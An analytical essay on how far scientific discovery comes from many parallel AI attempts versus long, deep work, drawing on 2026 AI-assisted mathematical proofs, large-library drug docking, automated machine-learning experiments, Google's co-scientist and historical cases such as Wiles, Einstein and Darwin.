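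Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on the same step. According to Scientific American, they took up the method about a year earlier with help from Anthropic's models. Progress was slow until 15 August, when they proved that the Euler equations could break down. Scientific American also reports that Buckmaster alleged OpenAI had heard about the pair's progress and adopted their method. He appears to have suggested that OpenAI also benefited from work the pair did using its models. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, but says it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

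Both teams relied heavily on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they began their 88 hours with a method that others had spent years developing. If most attempts without that method would have followed the 2013 approach, the method may have raised the chance of success per attempt more than any number of extra agents could have.

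It is less clear how much the agents' own Euler solution contributed. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said this solution used completely different means from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. So the Euler solution may have supplied ideas for the final proof, or it may mainly have led OpenAI to put its agents on the right problem. In the second case, fewer of the run's mathematical results built on one another than the sequence of steps suggests.

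### One mathematician and Claude on the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same statement about a family of related functions. Alpöge released it only in Lean. By the next day, independent mathematicians had used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*).

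Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student, when he planned to attack it decades later and tried to learn every tool that might be useful. The direct work took much less time. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his timeline, which starts with a result that OpenAI published on 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November. That result was part of OpenAI's release on 372 open problems, so one of the year's deepest efforts began with a result that a model had found during a very broad one.

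In that result, Alpöge recognised a version of a method that Sergei Stepanov invented to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof requires a bound on the number of points on a curve with coordinates in a finite number system. His method is to construct a function that is zero at each of those points. If the function behaves like a polynomial of degree D, it has at most D zeros, counting repeated ones. If each point is a zero of multiplicity m, meaning it counts m times, there can be at most D/m points, so a high multiplicity gives a strong bound.

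People find multiplicities by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. OpenAI's version did not use multiplicity. Alpöge planned to recover it by combining two ideas he had seen work together in a simpler setting. This led him and Claude to theta lifts, which turn a highly symmetric function of one kind into a function of another kind. Each lift in a chain would serve as one more unit of multiplicity.

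In Alpöge's timeline, the work builds on itself. He and Claude had reached multiplicity one by early October, and by 20 October they had settled on which sum over the primes to control. When they reached multiplicity two, Alpöge was confident that more lifts would give more multiplicity and that they would succeed. Claude then proposed a chain of √X lifts for a sum over primes up to X, or 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there had been tens of such moments.

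Alpöge supplied the goal, the two ideas and the setting in which to combine them. Claude extended the chain of ideas and did much of the technical work on the symmetric functions, in which Alpöge says he is not an expert. He writes that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." He wrote this within days of finishing, he works for the company that makes Claude, and Claude itself compiled the timeline. The timeline records ideas but doesn't count the attempts behind each one, so it is weaker evidence about the process than the logs of the zeta-zeros run.

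It does look much more like depth than the other efforts. For 41 days, one person, Alpöge, decided what to keep and what to try next, and he had changed himself over many years to be able to do that. This is the most demanding of the three meanings of depth given at the start. Claude's unguided attempts at the same hypothesis in the summer had failed, but by November Alpöge also had the October result and quite possibly a stronger model. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage has noticed that Alpöge is unusually good at getting new theorems out of AI. He writes in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that he doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing, and guesses that it is "some of both".

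As with the October proofs, the proof's length is a poor guide to the search behind it. The original was about 17 million lines long. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version that proved the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Similarly, one idea produces all thousand lifts in the example above, so they are not a thousand separate discoveries.

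Others could also build on the result quickly. On 29 November, nine days after the announcement, Axiom Math (2026) extended the method to a wider class of functions in *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*. The extension combines Alpöge and Claude's approach with three theorems from the literature. Before 20 November, no number of attempts could have started from that result.

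### Fermat's Last Theorem and the shared graph

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, after years of work. In August 2026, a team of Claude agents rewrote a simplified version of that proof in Lean. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that they produced 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines of code in eleven days, or more than 100 theorems an hour. The agents wrote about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

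Anthropic reports that several initial attempts with many agents failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from a group at Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab involved, describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs.

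Each unit of work on the platform, called a card, contains one statement and its proof, once someone has found it. The cards form a graph that shows which theorems depend on which others. An agent can look up what still needs proving, take a card and prove its statement while assuming the statements it depends on, even if those haven't been proved yet. The agent doesn't need to know how the rest of the project works, and it doesn't need to remember much because the graph is still there when its session ends. Every statement has a description in ordinary language, so agents can find and reuse earlier results.

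This is the arrangement suggested earlier for long proofs. The main danger is a false statement, because no number of agents can prove it and others may already be relying on it. Agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone started on its proof, and caught several false ones. They also corrected one another's plans. On the third day, one agent pointed out a mistake in another's argument, and the other agent dropped its planned approach. On the fourth, one agent expected a lemma to take days, and another noticed that it depended on one of the hardest theorems in the project.

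On the morning of the fifth day, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the remaining work on one major theorem, due to Barry Mazur, would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Humans occasionally set priorities and offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the final theorem.

Kevin Buzzard, who leads an Imperial College London project to formalise the same theorem, said the result tells us nothing about mathematics and everything about what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. He is mostly right as far as breadth and depth are concerned, because the agents knew the theorem was true and had a published argument to follow. Wiles had neither a proof to follow nor a list of statements that would lead to one. The run shows that the work of carrying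 out a known argument divides well among many workers, but not that the work of finding one would.

The line between the two is not perfectly sharp, though. A published proof skips steps that Lean requires, and the agents had to decide how to break the argument into 29,511 statements. They sometimes also had to find a new route. On the fifth day, for example, one agent got stuck on a step about a curve and got past it by switching from geometry to algebra. On the seventh day they reorganised part of the graph, and the number of proved theorems that counted toward the final result fell for a while. Mathematicians looking for a new proof also make and revise plans, but with much less certainty that any plan will work.

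### The missing comparison

The failed early attempts on Fermat suggest that how agents share results can matter as much as how many agents there are. But those agents were also trying to work together, so their failure doesn't show what isolated agents would have done. A project like this would have been hopeless for isolated agents, since each would have had to prove all 29,511 theorems. At 200,000 tokens per theorem, that is about six billion tokens, or about 460 times as many as the average Navier–Stokes agent wrote.

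For Navier–Stokes, the answer is much less obvious. The average of 13 million tokens per agent is within the range that Leech and colleagues estimated for a single session in the October release, and some of those sessions solved famous problems. If the agents hadn't communicated, OpenAI would have had roughly 10,000 such sessions on one problem. By the 3/p rule, a 0.03% chance of success per session would have given a 95% chance that at least one succeeded. Nobody knows whether the actual chance was close to that. The messages between agents would have been unnecessary if it was one in a thousand, but essential if it was one in a billion.

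The most direct test would be to run the same number of isolated agents with the same model, starting material and time. OpenAI's account doesn't include such a run, and nobody else appears to have published one of that size. Published comparisons between teams and isolated agents used at most about 100 agents, on much easier tasks. Repeating the Navier–Stokes effort without communication between agents would be expensive. Bubeck put the cost of the original at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra.

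Starting with the Euler problem would be much cheaper. About 100 agents solved it in 50 hours. If they wrote at the same average rate as the Navier–Stokes agents, they used about 740 million tokens, which would cost around $37,000 at the price in Willison's calculation. For $740,000, OpenAI could run ten teams of 100 agents that communicate and ten sets of 100 that don't, then count how many teams and how many sets find a proof. If isolated agents sometimes succeeded, their success rate would show roughly how many isolated agents it takes to replace one team.

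Because the Euler solution is now public, the agents in such a test would have to work without internet access, on a version of the model from before the solution's release. OpenAI had such a version in early September and can still run the test if it kept a copy.

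## Outside mathematics, which discoveries can be found by trying many candidates?

An agent that finds a proof can have Lean check it the same day. An agent that proposes a new drug has to wait for somebody to make the drug and test it. Outside mathematics, trying many candidates should work well when four conditions hold:

1. Somebody has already stated the question, clearly enough to recognise an answer.
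2. Checking a candidate costs little.
3. A complete solution is short enough to appear in one attempt.
4. Failures cost little.

For some problems, candidate solutions are easy to check but do harm when they fail. A city can count the accidents at a redesigned junction, for example, but a bad design injures people.

### Screening billions of molecules

Drug discovery often starts with a search for a small molecule that binds to a particular protein. In virtual screening, a docking program tries a model of each molecule in many positions in a pocket of the protein and scores how well it fits. Chemists then make and test some of the molecules with the best scores. The molecules needn't exist yet, because suppliers offer billions that they can make to order.

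Searching for molecules that bind a protein comes close to meeting all four conditions. Researchers choose the protein before the search begins, a single molecule is a complete answer, and a failure wastes one synthesis. Scoring also takes very little computation. Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues docked 1.6 billion molecules in 86 hours on 1,500 processors, or about 0.3 seconds of processor time per molecule (*Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, 2026).

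Larger libraries seem to produce better molecules. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026) searched 13.2 billion molecules for inhibitors of AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. They report a hit rate (the share of tested molecules that work) of 37%, compared with 25% in an earlier screen of 1.7 billion molecules and 2% in one of 99 million.

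Those three figures exaggerate the trend. Chemists tested only 44 molecules from the smallest library, so a hit rate of 2% means one hit. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) reports that the hit rate only doubled between the two earlier screens, probably because the paper used a different cut-off for a hit. Of the 241 molecules that Mailhot and colleagues tested from the largest library, 44% count as hits with a cut-off of 400 micromolar, but only 10% do with a cut-off of 10 micromolar (lower means more potent). The 2025 paper also found that hit rates stabilize only after several hundred tests. The larger of its two screens produced fifty times as many inhibitors, but mostly because chemists tested 35 times as many molecules.

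A fairer comparison holds the number of laboratory tests fixed. Mailhot and colleagues compared 187 molecules from the library of 13.2 billion with the 187 top-scoring tested molecules from the library of 1.7 billion. The larger library, about eight times the size, yielded 27 inhibitors more potent than 13 micromolar, about two and a half times the 11 from the smaller one.

Results vary between proteins. For CB2, a receptor that responds to cannabis-like molecules, Rachman and colleagues found a hit rate of about 17% whether they screened 7 million or 2.6 billion molecules, although the best molecule from the larger library bound at least 14 times more strongly. They tested only 34 molecules from the smaller library, so its true hit rate is uncertain. The review *G protein-coupled receptors* gives a hit rate of 24% for an early screen of 138 million molecules against a dopamine receptor.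 One team reported a hit rate of about 3.4% for its entry in *CACHE Challenge #1*, a contest in finding active molecules by computer.

### Scoring errors at the top of the list

Larger libraries also contain more molecules that score well only because of flaws in the scoring program. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, found that the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily each time the library grew by the same factor. The very best score improved faster, but because of such flaws. When they docked 1.3 billion molecules against one receptor, the program had put a hydrogen atom in the wrong place in more than 98 of the top 100.

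Their worked example shows why this happens. Suppose one molecule in 100,000 gets a falsely excellent score, and chemists can test only the top 100. A library of a million contains ten such molecules, which take up 10% of the tests, but a library of a billion contains 10,000, enough to take up all of them. This is the same over-optimisation that can ruin best-of-n with a weak scorer, except that here each mistake wastes a synthesis.

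The errors are hard to fix in advance because they are rare and differ from one protein to the next, but they are concentrated at the top of the list. In the screen of 1.3 billion, they almost disappeared below the top 100,000, where many promising molecules remained. Lyu and colleagues therefore suggest testing 20 molecules from each of five bands, from the top 100 down to the top million. In their simulations of large libraries, this reduced the share of false leads from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

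### Building on the first hits

Even in virtual screening, the most efficient searches use earlier results. To avoid docking all 13.2 billion molecules in a library, Mailhot and colleagues scored a random 1% of them and chose up to 100 high-scoring molecules that were as different from one another as possible. The program then found molecules similar to those, docked them, chose a new set from the best, and repeated this. It found 80% of the top-scoring molecules after docking only about 0.15% more of the library. They could measure this because they had separately docked all 360 million molecules with the negative charge that AmpC inhibitors almost always need.

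This works because similar molecules tend to have similar scores, so finding a good one helps locate others. Independent draws from the library would not use that information.

Chemists can also improve a hit directly. Rachman and colleagues tested slightly altered versions of weak hits from their screens, which raised potency 10- to 140-fold in three families of molecules. Expanding the library about 370-fold had improved the best binding by a factor of at least 14, so a few rounds of follow-up on a weak hit achieved about as much as billions of extra candidates. These figures come from one receptor, and the large library helped with both methods, since many of the altered molecules could be ordered from it.

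### Machine-learning experiments with a score

Automated machine-learning research can be done without a laboratory. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which gives an agent the code for training a small language model. According to VentureBeat, the agent changes the code, trains the model for about five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model gets better at predicting text. One overnight run of 126 experiments reduced the prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697.

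In a two-day run, the agent tried about 700 changes and found roughly 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Each successful change saved about 0.6% on average. The improvements also worked on larger models, which suggests that they weren't just the result of picking lucky measurements.

Tobias Lütke, chief executive of the software company Shopify, applied a variant to Liquid, the company's program for turning templates into web pages. According to Willison, about 120 experiments over two days made Liquid 53% faster at reading and displaying templates. The agent ran the existing tests as well as the speed measurements, which made it harder to gain speed by breaking something.

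Both projects started with a stated goal, and failed attempts used few resources, but the full improvement had too many parts to find in one attempt. A five-minute experiment run on its own might find one of the 20 useful changes to the training code, but would have almost no chance of finding all 20. Keeping each success made the search feasible, just as the combination lock is easier to open when each dial clicks at the right number.

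The 700 experiments may not have had to run in order. If the gains from the useful changes simply add up, 700 machines could have tested one change each, and somebody could then have combined the ones that helped. The tests would have taken little more than five minutes. This approach would miss any change that helps only after another one is in place, and nobody has published how many of the 20 were like that.

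Fortune (2026) reports that critics saw little new in Karpathy's autoresearch because companies had for years used automated trial and error to improve AI models, under the name AutoML. Those systems usually choose changes at random or by evolutionary methods, whereas Karpathy's agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what to change. Karpathy replied that some of the older methods were far less powerful. If he is right, the advantage comes from better guesses rather than more guesses, because each experiment uses about the same resources with either method.

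### The AI co-scientist and the stolen tails

Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, produces hypotheses for laboratories to test. It uses several copies of the language model Gemini, some to propose hypotheses and others to criticise them. The system compares hypotheses two at a time in a tournament of simulated debates and gives each a chess-style rating based on the results. It then revises and combines the best ones and enters the new versions in the tournament. The copies work in parallel but are coordinated, and the system relies on Gemini's own judgement to verify the hypotheses.

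The best-known test came from José Penadés's group at Imperial College London, which studies stretches of DNA that are found inside bacteria and use viruses to spread. One kind has the genes for a virus's head but not for the tail a virus needs to get into a cell, yet it turns up in many species of bacteria. The group had spent most of a decade working out how it gets into so many species, and had not yet published the answer. The DNA packs itself into its own heads and attaches tails from different viruses, and each kind of tail fits different bacteria.

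According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), the co-scientist returned five ranked explanations within two days, and the first was the same as that of Penadés's group. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*, the paper the group wrote with Google, adds that some of the five suggested new lines of research for the laboratory. Penadés was so surprised that he emailed Google to ask whether it had access to his computer, which it did not.

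But the system had a lot of help. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the researchers gave it their question, introduction and list of references. One reference was particularly close to the answer. According to a New Scientist article that brianpeiris reposted on a forum, the group had published a paper in 2023 on how this DNA "steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". At the time, they thought it could take tails only from viruses infecting the same cell, but they later discovered that it could also use tails floating outside. Penadés told the magazine, "Everything was already published, but in different bits."

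This objection is strong because people who knew the answer had written the introduction and chosen the references, which probably narrowed the search a great deal even if they tried to reveal nothing. If someone had asked a co-scientist the same question in 2015, it could not have used the 2023 paper, because the group had not yet done the work. So the system could have saved the group some time near the end, but not the whole decade.

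The comparison between two days and ten years is also misleading because the co-scientist produced a hypothesis, while the group produced both a hypothesis and the experiments that confirmed it. Without those experiments, nobody would have known that the first of the five explanations was right.

Even so, the group had access to the clues too. New Scientist suggests that the system may have succeeded because it overlooked the apparent restriction to viruses in the same cell, which had held the researchers back. If so, a fresh attempt had the same advantage here as on the mathematical problems where experts believed the wrong answer. Five hypotheses are also few enough for a laboratory to test. Maria Liakata, a professor of natural language processing quoted by Horizons, was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information into new knowledge, but called the Google study "more of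 a showcase paper".

### Later tests of the co-scientist

A result that nobody knew in advance is better evidence. Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates and the co-scientist chose three. Google DeepMind reports that neither of Peltz's drugs helped in tests on live human liver cells, while two of the co-scientist's drugs blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate.

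With only five drugs, luck could easily explain the difference. If two of the five work, a random split into groups of three and two puts both working drugs in the group of three 30% of the time. Peltz also told PsyPost that the single prompt had been "carefully prepared" and specified the research area and the experimental method. As in the study of stolen tails, an expert had already turned a broad problem into a narrow question.

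Google also tested some of the system's suggestions for using existing drugs against acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Some of the drugs inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. Scientists reviewed the suggestions and decided which to test, so the result reflects their judgement as well as the system's.

More informative numbers may come soon. Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May that it was making the co-scientist available to individual researchers, and the company is paying some independent scientists to test the system's hypotheses in the laboratory. If these scientists publish all their failures, others can calculate a hit rate, as in virtual screening.

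### A laboratory that can test 50 of 10,000 ideas

Suppose a model writes 10,000 proposals, ten of which are right, and a laboratory can test 50. A filter, such as a simulation or a panel of model judges, keeps eight of the ten right proposals and rejects some of the wrong ones. The laboratory then tests 50 of the remaining proposals, chosen at random, or all of them if fewer than 50 remain.

| Wrong proposals rejected | Proposals left | Right ones tested, on average | Chance of testing at least one right one |
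|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10,000 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 90% | 1,007 | 0.4 | 34% |
| 99% | 108 | 3.7 | over 99% |
| 99.9% | 18 | 8 | 100% |

Writing 100,000 proposals instead of 10,000 would not help a laboratory with the 90% or 99% filter. The right and wrong proposals would increase in the same proportion, and the laboratory would still test only 50. More proposals help only if the filter can rank the additional right ones near the top.

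The laboratory's own tests are also sometimes wrong. If their false-positive rate is 5%, the laboratory with the 90% filter will get about six false positives for every true one.

Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, attributes much of the difference between fields to how slow and expensive it is to check candidates. In mathematics and the search for better programs, checking takes almost no time or money, so systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved results on decades-old open problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Zitnik concludes that AI systems there need to work in depth, reasoning over days to months and learning from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

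Slow tests alone can make it impractical to try every candidate. If each batch of 50 tests takes three months, working through all 10,000 proposals takes 50 years. A laboratory in that position has to use the results of the first batch to choose the second. A country can't try even 50 central-bank policies at once, and a trial of whether a drug prevents liver failure within five years takes at least five years. Peltz's tests on liver cells avoided that wait, but they can't show whether the drugs work in patients.

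A survey suggests that this bottleneck already affects many scientists. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that surveyed 637 scientists. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Of those who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have overrepresented frequent AI users.

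### Questions that need a new concept

Researchers can't try many candidates until they know what a candidate would look like. A docking program can search billions of molecules for ones that bind to the receptor CB2, but biologists first have to discover the receptor, learn that it matters and determine its shape. The search can't produce the idea of a receptor, because its candidates are all molecules.

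The co-scientist also started from concepts that other people had developed. Its question was how DNA with instructions for heads but not tails gets into so many species. Biologists had to find such DNA and notice that the tails were missing before anyone could ask that.

A model can propose new concepts too, since it can write down any sentence, but it is hard to tell which of 10,000 new concepts is worth keeping. A molecule either binds to the protein or it doesn't, whereas people often learn a concept's value only after they have used it to explain things or ask better questions, which can take years. People who mention Darwin or Einstein usually have this kind of conceptual discovery in mind.

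### Will simulations and robots remove the bottleneck?

Better simulations and automated laboratories could both expand what researchers can check. In the example of the 10,000 proposals, improving the filter from 90% to 99% raises the average number of right proposals tested from 0.4 to 3.7. Keeping the 90% filter but testing 500 proposals instead of 50 raises it to about 4. A laboratory that can do both might find most of the right proposals instead of almost none.

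Simulation can work well in virtual screening, where imperfect scores let chemists find useful molecules among billions with a few hundred tests. But chemists need to know the protein's shape, and the protein must have a pocket that suits the method. Mailhot and colleagues expect docking to work poorly on the open surfaces where two proteins meet. For many questions in biology, people don't yet have the data to build a simulation even as good as docking.

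Automated laboratories already use robots and AI to run experiments around the clock, in fields from battery chemistry to cancer therapies (Sisson, 2026, *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*). The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of such laboratories, and Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are also investing in them. But Google DeepMind describes them as expensive, at an early stage of development and suited to only some fields. The Stanford data scientist James Zou, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that the experiments people can automate are "mostly some chemistry experiments" and that work with animals is much harder.

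Robots also can't shorten a series of experiments that each depend on the last. If each experiment needs a cell culture that takes two weeks to grow, ten of them will take at least 20 weeks.

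## What does human research show about long work by few and parallel work by many?

People who think that some discoveries need years of work by one person usually mention Andrew Wiles, Albert Einstein and Charles Darwin. All three left enough notebooks, letters and recollections for historians to see how they spent those years.

### Wiles and an abandoned method

Wiles started serious work on Fermat's Last Theorem in 1986, after Ken Ribet proved that the theorem would follow from part of another conjecture. That conjecture says that every elliptic curve, given by a certain kind of cubic equation, matches a modular form, a highly symmetric function from a different part of mathematics. Wiles could now prove the theorem by showing that a large family of elliptic curves had matching modular forms, without working directly on aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ.

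He worked on it in near secrecy for seven years. By 1991 he had reduced much of the problem to proving a limit on the size of a certain group. He tried and failed to prove that limit using Iwasawa theory, which he knew well. Then he heard about a new method by Matthias Flach and spent about two years extending it. He announced a proof in June 1993, but within months Nick Katz, who was checking the manuscript, found a gap in the part that used Flach's method.

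Wiles worked on the gap for another year, much of it with his former student Richard Taylor. In September 1994, while trying to understand why Flach's method failed, he saw that the reason was what he needed to make the Iwasawa approach work. That approach, which he had given up three years earlier, completed the proof. Someone who started from the latest draft in 1994 would have had little reason to try it.

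The years also gave other people time to do work that Wiles needed. In 1989, Barry Mazur published the theory that provides the framework for the proof, and Flach's method came later. If Wiles had thought ten times faster in 1986, he would have had to invent these tools himself.

### Einstein and a right answer rejected

In 1907 Einstein realised that a person in free fall doesn't feel their own weight, and concluded that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. From this he predicted that gravity bends light. In 1911 he calculated how much the Sun would bend it, but got only half the right amount because he had not yet considered that space might be curved. By 1912 he had changed the question from how gravity acts as a force to how matter curves space and time. His friend Marcel Grossmann told him that mathematicians had already worked out the geometry he needed.

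Einstein's notebook from the following winter contains equations very close to the ones he published in November 1915. He rejected them, apparently because he thought they would contradict Newton's law where gravity is weak and would violate the conservation of energy. In 1913 he and Grossmann published a different theory. He and another friend, Michele Besso, used it to calculate the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit. They got 18 arcseconds per century, but astronomers had measured about 43 that Newton's theory couldn't explain.

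In the autumn of 1915, Einstein found further faults in his 1913 theory and returned to equations he had rejected. He then tested the new theory by repeating the Mercury calculation with methods he and Besso had developed for the earlier one, and got 43 arcseconds per century.

Einstein had rejected a right answer because it failed his check. In independent sampling such a mistake does little harm, because another attempt may produce the same answer, but a person who rejects a right answer may spend years on something else. A colleague with the same notebook and different expectations might have saved Einstein some of that time. The mathematician David Hilbert heard Einstein lecture in the summer of 1915 and submitted his own paper on the problem five days before Einstein's final one, although historians dispute how complete Hilbert's equations were. Hilbert had worked on the problem for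 only a few months, but he started from eight years of Einstein's results.

### Darwin and the twenty years after the idea

Darwin opened his first notebook on how species change in July 1837. He soon dropped an early idea that species, like individuals, have a fixed lifespan. In September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus on how populations outgrow their food supply, and saw that individuals with useful variations would survive more often. He had found his central idea in about 14 months, but he didn't publish it for another 20 years.

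Darwin wrote a long essay on his theory in 1844, then studied barnacles for eight years. In the essay he had assumed that wild species vary only a little, but he found that barnacles varied in almost every part, which meant natural selection had far more variation to act on. In the 1850s he asked why the descendants of one species become so different from one another, a question he had overlooked in 1844. His answer was that varieties with different ways of life compete less.

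In June 1858 Darwin received an essay by Alfred Russel Wallace that described the same mechanism, natural selection. Like Darwin, Wallace had the idea quickly after long preparation. He thought of it during a fever and wrote it up within days, but he had also read Malthus and had spent most of the previous ten years collecting animals in the Amazon and Southeast Asia.

### The people who spent years and failed

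These cases are famous because the work succeeded. Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism, and never found one. Christos Papakyriakopoulos, who had proved important theorems in topology, worked for years on the Poincaré conjecture and died in 1976 without proving it. We hear about these failures because both men were known for other work. A mathematician who spends ten years on a problem without making progress usually has nothing to publish.

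Suppose 100 mathematicians each spend seven years on a famous problem and one of them solves it. The solver's biography will describe seven years of work, but the field spent 700 years in total. OpenAI's October results raised the same issue, but outsiders knew that the company had tried about 4,000 problems, whereas nobody has a comparable figure for human careers.

Some facts in the three cases hold regardless of this selection. Wiles did use his abandoned method, and Einstein did reuse the Mercury calculation. But the cases can't show how often long work succeeds, or whether 100 people working for a month each would have done better than one person working for eight years.

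### Discoveries that several people made

Wallace's letter is one example of independent discovery, which is very common. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, the telephone and natural selection. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton reported on 264 such cases he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people had made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51, four in 17, and five or more in 17.

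If all discoveries were equally likely to occur to each of many researchers, the numbers would follow a Poisson distribution, the standard pattern for rare independent events. Given 179 pairs and 51 triples, one would expect only about two discoveries made by five or more people, not 17. Some discoveries were probably much easier than others at the time, just as benchmark problems differ in difficulty. (Historians may also be more likely to notice a discovery that many people made.)

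Simultaneous discovery is good evidence that a field often doesn't depend on one particular person, but weaker evidence that short attempts are enough, because the people who made the same discovery had usually each worked on it for a long time. Newton and Leibniz, for example, each developed calculus over years. These cases also show how much the timing of a discovery depends on earlier results. Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus and the geologist Charles Lyell's work on the great age of the Earth, neither of which would have been available a century earlier, even to a thousand naturalists.

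### Do more works produce more hits?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton has found that the number of influential works a scientist or composer produces rises roughly in proportion to their total output. The share that become influential stays about the same in productive and unproductive periods. Simonton calls this the equal-odds rule, and it resembles the formula for repeated sampling. If 5% of a researcher's papers are hits, 20 papers give a 64% chance of at least one hit, and 100 papers give a 99% chance.

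A 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues supports part of this. They found that a scientist's most cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their publications. But they also found that some scientists' papers consistently tend to have more impact than others'.

The rule describes finished works, not short attempts. *On the Origin of Species* counts as one work, and so does Wiles's main paper. Dividing his seven years into 28 three-month projects would not have produced 28 chances at proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A researcher's hundredth paper also draws on the previous 99. Simonton's finding gives an experienced person good reason to try many things, but it can't show how well the same number of attempts by beginners would do.

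### What the Polymath projects solved

The Polymath projects tested coordinated parallel work. In January 2009 the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked on his blog whether a large group could solve a problem in public, with everyone posting small ideas as they had them. The first target was a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem implies that a player who holds any fixed share of the cells in a game of noughts and crosses must have a complete line if the game has enough dimensions. Other mathematicians had proved it in 1991, but with tools from a distant field. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments and outlined an elementary proof.

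A later Polymath project built on a result by Yitang Zhang, who had worked alone for years. In 2013 Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by less than 70 million. Within a few months, participants had improved every part of his argument and reduced the bound to 4,680. James Maynard then reduced it to 600 with a different method, which Terence Tao had also found independently. A second round of the project used that method to reach 246. The group improved existing methods very quickly, but both methods came from people working outside the project.

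The group stalled on the Erdős discrepancy problem, which asks whether every infinite sequence of +1s and −1s has arbitrarily large sums along evenly spaced terms, such as every third one. Participants started in 2010 and reduced the problem to a special class of sequences, but then progress slowed and most of them left. In 2015 Tao solved the problem by combining that reduction with a new theorem by Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł, after a reader of his blog suggested a possible connection. More participants in 2010 could not have used that theorem unless they had proved it themselves, but the group's reduction did save Tao a step.

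### Small and large teams

The best-known statistical evidence on team size is Wu, Wang and Evans, in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. Their 2019 study covered more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. It measured whether later work replaced a paper's sources or continued to use them. For a given paper, the disruption index is

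$$D=\frac{N_F-N_B}{N_F+N_B+N_R}$$

where N_F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, N_B the number that cite both, and N_R the number that cite only its references. If 60 later papers cite the paper alone, 40 cite it together with its references, and 300 cite only the references, D is 0.05. A paper that made its sources obsolete would have a D close to 1.

Wu and colleagues found that D falls as teams grow. Evans concluded that funders should favour breadth by supporting "a bunch of smaller and largely disconnected efforts" (*Bigger teams aren't always better in science and tech*, UChicago News).

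Critics think the result comes largely from how people cite. Reference lists have grown longer over the decades, which lowers D, and teams have grown too. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) explains that an analysis that ignores these changes can make large teams look less disruptive simply because they are more recent. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024) found that the negative relationship between team size and D was very small and turned positive for teams of eight or more.

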